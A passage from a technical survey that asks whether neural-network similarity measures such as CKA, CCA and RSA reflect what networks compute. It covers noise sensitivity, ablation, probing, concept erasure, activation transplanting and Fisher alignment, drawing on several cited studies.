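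$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}(X)}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

For ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this is at most 0.03. The approximation assumes more noise neurons than inputs, but CKA is even lower with fewer noise neurons.

For example, a layer might have ten directions with a variance of 1, and a copy of it might add 90 directions of noise. The table gives the similarity between the layer and the copy for a very large number of inputs.

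| Variance of each noise direction | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 |

A linear probe could do equally well in every row by giving the noise zero weight. Mean CCA gives the right result here because it averages over the ten directions of the smaller representation, all of which have an exact match. If the original layer had its own noise, mean CCA would fall too.

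Qian and Pehlevan state that RSA also falls to zero. This seems to be a mistake for the version they define, which doesn't subtract the average distance. Their last expression equals the mean of the squared distances divided by their root mean square, which is about 0.91 for ten normally distributed dimensions of equal variance. The more common version of RSA, which uses a correlation, would fall to zero.

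The penalty uses linear regression in one direction, measuring how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's. A noisy copy still predicts the original perfectly, so adding noise doesn't reduce the penalty. In the opposite direction, the original can explain only about $k/n$ of the copy's variance.

### One function, many hidden representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every hidden representation that is compatible with a given function in a linear network with one hidden layer. The representation can vary in a familiar way, by any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, because the output weights can undo the map. It can also vary in how it represents input directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel their effect.

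If a network only has to fit its training data as well as possible, its hidden layer's table of dot products can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights so that the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. CKA compares these tables, so its score can vary widely among networks that compute the same function.

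The freedom largely disappears if the network must also keep certain quantities small. Braun and colleagues considered two such requirements, one to minimize the size of all the weights and one to minimize the size of the hidden activations and output weights. Under either requirement, the data determine the table completely, and the hidden representation can vary only by a rotation or reflection. The two requirements can lead to different tables, so two networks that compute the same function can have imperfect similarity if each meets a different requirement.

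Another test let networks drift at random among weights that fit the data perfectly. RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably if at least one had no size requirement, whether or not the two computed the same function. The scores stayed constant if both had a size requirement.

Robustness to noise in the weights rules out arbitrary hidden representations because it favors small activations and small output weights. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't rule them out. For example, suppose a network with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, two hidden neurons and two outputs copies its inputs to its outputs. Making the second hidden neuron ten times as active and its output weight a tenth as large leaves the outputs the same, but CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.71. Small random errors in the weights then cause about 25 times as much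 squared error in the output.

The same reasoning makes the most extreme examples in this section less likely in practice. A distant group of points or strong irrelevant noise is harmless only if the next layer's weights cancel it exactly. If those weights are slightly off, the large activations affect the output. Training methods that favor small weights should therefore discourage such solutions, but don't rule them out.

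Braun and colleagues found that a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits could also keep its function while its hidden activations changed. They altered its activations on 1,024 images until together these resembled a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before. They also altered trained networks without changing their outputs at all, by rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding ones with no outgoing weights. Adding noise to the weights then reduced accuracy faster in the altered networks than in the originals.

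Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, measured how much rescaling affects similarity scores in three large pretrained image classifiers. Armenta multiplied every neuron's activation by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the rest of the network to keep the outputs the same. Over 50 repetitions on 25,000 images, the average CKA between the original and rescaled versions of the last hidden layer was 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the network. Procrustes distance, calculated without normalization, reached 23% to 30% of its maximum. The rescaling would leave CCA and PWCCA scores unchanged because it is an invertible linear map.

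CKA still ranked the functionally identical pairs far above the others. Different architectures scored between 0.36 and 0.54 with each other, and trained networks scored at most 0.06 with untrained ones. But a researcher who took a CKA of 0.9 as evidence of a functional change would be wrong. Drawing the random factors from a wider range would lower CKA further.

Harder tasks may leave fewer ways to change a network without changing its function. *Contravariance Theory* considers networks in which the task uses every neuron, which rules out idle and duplicate ones. It proves that if two such networks match up to an invertible linear map and a shift in two adjacent layers, their individual neurons also match in the earlier layer. For a common type of neuron, however, this match allows any change of scale, so the theorem doesn't rule out the rescaling that Armenta tested.

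### When a geometric change matters

Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with CKA when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from the internet, but they don't conclude that researchers should abandon it. They acknowledge that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. When networks are trained in the same way from different seeds, nothing in the training favors a misleading CKA map.

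However, outliers do occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) that traced the blocks of similar layers in large networks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. A researcher can easily check for this by plotting the largest principal components, or by removing the most distant points and recomputing the score.

A more basic reply is that CKA measures geometry, and moving half of the points far away is a large geometric change. A low score is then correct, and the error is treating it as a measure of function. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) follows this reasoning, citing Davari and colleagues' results and using linear CKA only to describe global geometry, not to judge whether two models are equivalent for a task.

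This reply is persuasive, partly because geometry affects some functions. If one class moves relative to the others, a search system that retrieves the nearest stored items will return different results, even though a linear classifier's decisions stay the same. But if a CKA score can fall to 0.1 without any change in what a linear probe can decode, a low score isn't evidence of a functional difference without a separate measurement. Accepting the reply therefore means giving up the use of CKA that the specificity test was meant to check.

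Some differences that look irrelevant on one task matter elsewhere. Qian and Pehlevan's penalized networks solved the same tasks as standard ones but relied more on oscillating activity. The standard networks usually did better under their training conditions, but some of the penalized ones did better when the inputs were much noisier. A low similarity score between the two kinds of network would have correctly indicated that they could behave differently outside those conditions.

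### What follows from a low score

High similarity is better evidence about function than low similarity. Almudévar and Ortega show that representations with the same information are equally useful for every task, but the converse does not hold. Their guarantee of equal usefulness also applies when only some predictors are allowed. If a permitted map turns one representation into another without loss, any predictor that works on the second also works on the first after applying the map. If such maps exist in both directions, the two representations support the same tasks equally well.

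Almudévar and Ortega found the same asymmetry in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They measured representational similarity as the share of one layer's variance that a map from the other layer could explain, taking the lower value of the two directions. To measure functional similarity, they trained a connecting layer that fed one network's activations into the remaining layers of another, then divided the resulting accuracy by the second network's own accuracy. They counted two layers as functionally similar if this ratio was above 0.95 in both directions. They only compared networks with the same type of architecture and didn't include transformers.

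The guarantee also depends on the task. In a test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 broader groups, layers were almost always at least as interchangeable for the broad groups as for the detailed categories. Two layers can therefore be equivalent for recognizing animals but functionally different for telling similar animals apart.

In practice, "high" has to mean very close to lossless. A layer can lose a low-variance direction that holds a label and still have a CKA of 0.99 with the original, as the five-component example showed. Davari and colleagues found a related problem in the early layers of three image classifiers, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one untrained. CKA between the normal network and each of the others was relatively high, but linear probes showed that the layers weren't equally useful for classifying images.

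A low similarity score may come from a real loss of information, a distant group of points, strong noise or a harmless rescaling, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. To find out whether function has changed, they have to measure it directly, for example by training the same probe on both representations.

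## Decodable information and the information a network uses

The deletion test grades a similarity measure by probe accuracy, which can show that a layer contains information about sentiment, but not that later layers use it. In the earlier five-component example, deleting the three components that held the label reduced a probe to chance, while CKA stayed at 0.988. If the next layer gives those components zero weight, the deletion doesn't change the network's output, so a high CKA is appropriate when judged by what the network uses.

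The Harvard psychologist Talia Konkle and co-authors call an encoding a "representation" and reserve the capitalized "Representation" for an encoding that the rest of the system uses.

Ding and colleagues' deletion test can't distinguish decodable information from information the network uses. A test of the information BERT uses would delete the components inside the running model and measure how well it still predicted missing words.

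### Neurons that matter to probes and to networks

The usual way to find out whether a network uses certain neurons is ablation, which switches them off while the network runs. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared ablation with probing in four pretrained image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each layer and image class, they sorted the neurons by selectivity (how much more strongly a neuron responded to that class than to others) and average activation, then divided them into 16 equal groups.

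They trained a linear probe on each group to identify the class, and separately set the group's activations to zero in the running network. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

Probes did best on the most selective neurons, including those that responded more strongly to other classes than to the target class. Ablating the neurons that favored other classes didn't affect the network's ability to identify the target class. Most of the damage came from ablating neurons that were both selective for the target class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, zeroing those neurons moved the correct answer, "bookcase", down almost 300 places in the network's ranking. The neurons that were useful to the probes therefore only partly overlapped with those the network used.

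Part of the mismatch may come from setting activations to zero. If a neuron's activation is always 5, zeroing it changes the next layer's input on every image, but doesn't reduce a newly trained probe's accuracy or affect a similarity measure that centers the activations. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would remove the information without this shift.

### Grading similarity measures by ablation

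In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) used ablation to evaluate similarity measures. They ablated groups of units that seemed likely to carry information, then measured the change in the network's performance and in the information a linear decoder could extract. They then tested how well the similarity scores tracked each change.

Every measure tracked linear decodability more closely than it tracked performance. CKA and Procrustes did better on average than regularized versions of CCA, but by a smaller margin when tracking performance.

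The first result is consistent with how these measures are calculated. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA and CCA average the agreement between linear readouts, and that Procrustes distance limits how far such readouts can differ. None of these calculations uses the weights of the next layer.

The smaller lead is harder to interpret because the gaps between measures tend to shrink when all of them do worse. For example, if two measures had correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with decodability, and both correlations halved for performance, the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 even though their relative quality hadn't changed. So the result doesn't show that CCA is better suited to used information. But it is consistent with the HANS benchmark, where Ding and colleagues measured the accuracy of whole networks and CKA had the lowest correlation. Probe results alone aren't enough to choose a measure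 for predicting effects on a network.

### Why deleting one direction doesn't test necessity

Ablation can also mislead, because the information may survive elsewhere in the layer. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines a common procedure in which researchers remove a probe's direction from the running model and see whether task accuracy falls. They take a large fall as evidence that the model needs the information and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. In both cases, they assume that removing the direction removed the information.

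Jiang checked this by training a new probe after the deletion. The models were small Transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU) and two kinds of state-space model (Mamba and Mamba-2), each with four layers of 128 channels. They learned three tasks:

- parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far
- permutations, which asks for the current order of three objects after a series of moves
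- brackets, which asks how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested

The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 cases (four seeds for each of the 15 combinations of model and task).

A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose both neurons store a label $y$, so the activations are $(y, y)$, and the probe happens to read only the first. Deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second neuron without any loss. The network fails if its later layers read the first neuron and works normally if they read the second. (The example depends on the probe. If it gave both neurons equal weight, deleting its direction would remove $y$ completely.)

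Jiang found that deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task and by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. Neither result shows whether the models needed the information, because it was still present after the deletion.

Similarity measures also fail to detect the change in the two-neuron example, even though a network that reads only the first neuron loses the label. The activations $(y, y)$ and $(0, y)$ differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so CKA is 1 and the normalized Procrustes distance is 0.

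### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang's alternative uses iterative nullspace projection, the repeated form of concept erasure described earlier, inside the running model:

1. Train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance or 100 directions are gone.
2. Delete all these directions from the layer while the model performs its task.
3. Compute the relative drop in the model's accuracy $a$:

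$$\frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{ablated}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{chance}}}.$$

4. Compare it with the drop after deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

A relative drop of 1 means that the model has fallen to chance. The table gives some of the results, averaged over four seeds.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
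|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, Transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity and permutations, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. The models therefore relied on these directions, even though deleting one at a time had little effect.

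The bracket task shows why the random control is necessary. Deleting 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions does a lot of damage whatever they contain. When Jiang deleted only 32, the contrast for the Transformer was much clearer, with a drop of 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

However, most of the erasures were incomplete, as only three of the 15 combinations reached chance before the limit of 100 directions. After all 100 deletions, a new probe could still identify parity in the LSTM with 86% accuracy, although the model had lost nearly all of its ability. By the standard of Jiang's own check, this supports only the conclusion that the model needed the deleted directions, not that it needed parity, because the parity information was still there. The random subspaces also weren't matched for variance, which could explain part of the contrast.

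In one of the four Mamba models on the parity task, deleting 23 directions lowered the new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task as well as before. This was the only such case among the 60. A similarity measure that stayed high after this deletion would fail if judged by the probe but pass if judged by the model's performance.

The deletion was in the last layer, from which the model computes its answer, so the parity information must have survived in a form that the linear probe missed. The deletion therefore doesn't show that the model could do without parity. Jiang acknowledges that erasing what linear probes can read may leave information that a nonlinear reader could still use.

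The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most damage. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the bracket task. In both, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, at about 99%, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. These were single deletions, so they measure how fragile a layer is, not whether the model needs the information. But they suggest that Ding and colleagues' layer-depth benchmark, which compares layers by probe accuracy, might rank similarity measures differently if it compared layers by the effects of deletion.

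### Transplanting activity between networks

Ablation shows what one network relies on, but not whether two networks use information in the same way. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests this by moving activity from one network into another and checking whether the second then behaves as the first would have.

The method learns a rotation for each network, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ (with an overall scale), that gathers the activity relevant to behavior into a few coordinates. A matrix $D$ selects those coordinates. The intervention then replaces network B's state $h_B$ with

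$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\right].$$

Network B keeps the rest of its own activity. If network A had counted five objects when it produced $h_A$, network B should continue as if it had counted five. Training adjusts the rotations to produce this behavior while both networks' weights stay fixed. Training includes transfers in both directions and between different states of the same network. The score is the share of new trials with the correct behavior in the worse-performing direction.

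Testing both directions is important. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a layer is itself a map from its input to its output, but the reverse map may not exist because the layer can discard information.

Model Alignment Search is stricter than stitching, the connecting-layer method from the last section. Stitching replaces the whole state, so it only has to find one workable state for each response. It can also use activity that had no effect on the first network's behavior. In a comparison of recurrent networks, a stitching map of rank two was enough for nearly perfect transfer, while Model Alignment Search needed at least four dimensions.

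Grant trained small networks to read between one and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Transfer between two GRUs with different seeds was high for both the hidden states and the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for the symbols), but the embeddings' RSA similarity score was low. This is weak evidence against activation-based scores in general, because that score rose almost to its maximum when Grant replaced the rank correlation in the RSA formula with an ordinary correlation.

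CKA and RSA rated the hidden states of GRUs and two-layer Transformers as fairly similar, but transfer between them was low. Earlier work had found that these Transformers recompute the relevant number from the previous symbols at every step, whereas a GRU has to carry it forward in its hidden state. Both kinds of state can contain the number, so a high score is reasonable if the measure is meant to capture decodable information. But transplanting a new number into the Transformer at one step doesn't change the symbols it uses to recompute the number at the next step. The high scores therefore don't show that the networks solve the task in the same way.

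Low transfer on its own would be weaker evidence, because training may fail to find a suitable rotation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with three pretrained models. For each of the three pairs, a small network learned to map one model's middle-layer activations to the other's. The mapped activations identified the right one of 20 new questions 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

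Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped activations into the second model while it generated text. For one pair, the text matched the original question in 23% of trials, compared with none when the activations came from a different question. For the other two pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the receiving model, it never matched. The test used only 30 trials per pair and inserted activations at only one layer, so we can't tell whether Mistral doesn't use the mapped activations or the insertion method failed.

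Cárdenas Piepereit also found a high CKA where neither network had learned anything. Untrained versions of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, had a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 in their middle layers, compared with 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained versions. Cárdenas Piepereit's explanation is that a few very large activations dominate the trained models' scores. The small sample of 24 concept pairs may also have helped raise the untrained scores. CKA has a known bias toward its maximum when there are few inputs and many neurons, as Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*.

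### What activations alone leave open

If a score is computed only from one layer's activations, two networks with identical activations in that layer get the same score, whatever their later layers do. Braun and colleagues point out that changes to a network's later layers can change its function entirely without changing the representation. In their simulations, how well linear regression predicted one network's hidden activity from another's depended mainly on the type of solution each had found, not on whether they computed the same function.

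Comparing every layer, including the output, would reveal only some of these differences. Suppose two networks both have the hidden activations $(y, y)$, but one computes its output from the first neuron and the other from the second. Their activations are identical in every layer on every input, so no score based on activations can distinguish them. But deleting the first neuron disables only the network that uses it.

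Researchers often use CKA to predict whether training on one task will help with another. But Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Updates* that two tasks can have identical representations even though training on them changes the output layer in unrelated ways.

Let $a$ be the activations that enter the output layer on one example, and let $e$ be the error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is $e a^{\top}$. A task's Fisher matrix $F$ averages the products of the gradient's entries over many examples, so it summarizes the directions in which training pushes the weights. For independent examples from tasks $i$ and $j$, the overlap of the two matrices is

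$$\langle F_i, F_j \rangle = \mathbb{E}\left[(a^{\top}a')^2\,(e^{\top}e')^2\right].$$

Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives the Fisher alignment, which is 1 when a task is compared with itself.

Suppose one task is to label images as cats or dogs, and the other is to label the same images as indoors or outdoors. Each task's predictions and errors involve only its own two labels, so $e^{\top}e' = 0$ for every pair of examples and the Fisher alignment is 0. The activations are the same for both tasks, so CKA is 1. Comparing either task with itself gives 1 for both measures. The same CKA can therefore correspond to different Fisher alignments, so no formula can convert one into the other using CKA alone. This is also true of any other score based only on activations.

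The example is deliberately extreme, and Sweeney limits the theorem to output layers that share a common set of possible outputs. CKA still has some use in practice, since its correlation with Fisher alignment was 0.43 in one image classifier. But the problem also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B when the tasks had the same prompt and differed only in the word the model had to answer with. The activations were identical for all tasks, so scores based on them picked the best source of training data only 20% of the time, no better than guessing. An estimate of Fisher alignment picked it 67% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains, where the activations differed, the two approaches were competitive.

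Similarity scores can also miss how computation is divided among individual neurons. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bertram and colleagues added a training objective that changed how neurons group together by their responses. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, but networks trained with and without this objective differed in the structure of their connections and in their attributions, which estimate what contributes to an output. Bertram and colleagues stress that these measures were never meant to establish that two networks have the same mechanism.

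### The case for scores that need no task

Similarity scores can be useful because they don't depend on a chosen task. Ablation tests, by contrast, can only show whether a network uses something for the behavior the researcher measures. Suppose a direction in a language model encodes whether a text is in French, and a researcher tests the model only on English questions. Ablating the direction may have no effect, so the model would seem not to use it. A similarity measure that detected the ablation would then appear to give a false positive, even though the model had lost something it needs for other inputs.

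Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that networks can behave alike on one set of inputs and differently on others, so they treat measures of representation and of behavior as complementary. Balogh and Jelasity also warn that purely functional measures are "not a panacea".

Information that a network doesn't use can also matter. Someone who wants to make sure that a layer doesn't reveal a person's gender needs to know whether any classifier could decode gender from it, even if the network doesn't use that information. Fine-tuning can also make a network start using information it previously ignored. For these purposes, decodability is the right standard, and it isn't a flaw if a measure tracks decodability more closely than it tracks performance.

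These are good reasons to keep measures that don't depend on a task, but such measures are more sensitive to some differences than others. CKA is likely to miss a difference in low-variance directions, whether or not a known task would reveal it.

Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee for representations with the same information doesn't remove the need for interventions either, because it applies to the best possible predictors, not to the networks' existing later layers. A low similarity score can suggest where an ablation or a transplant is worth trying, but a high score doesn't justify skipping one, as the GRU and Transformer results showed.
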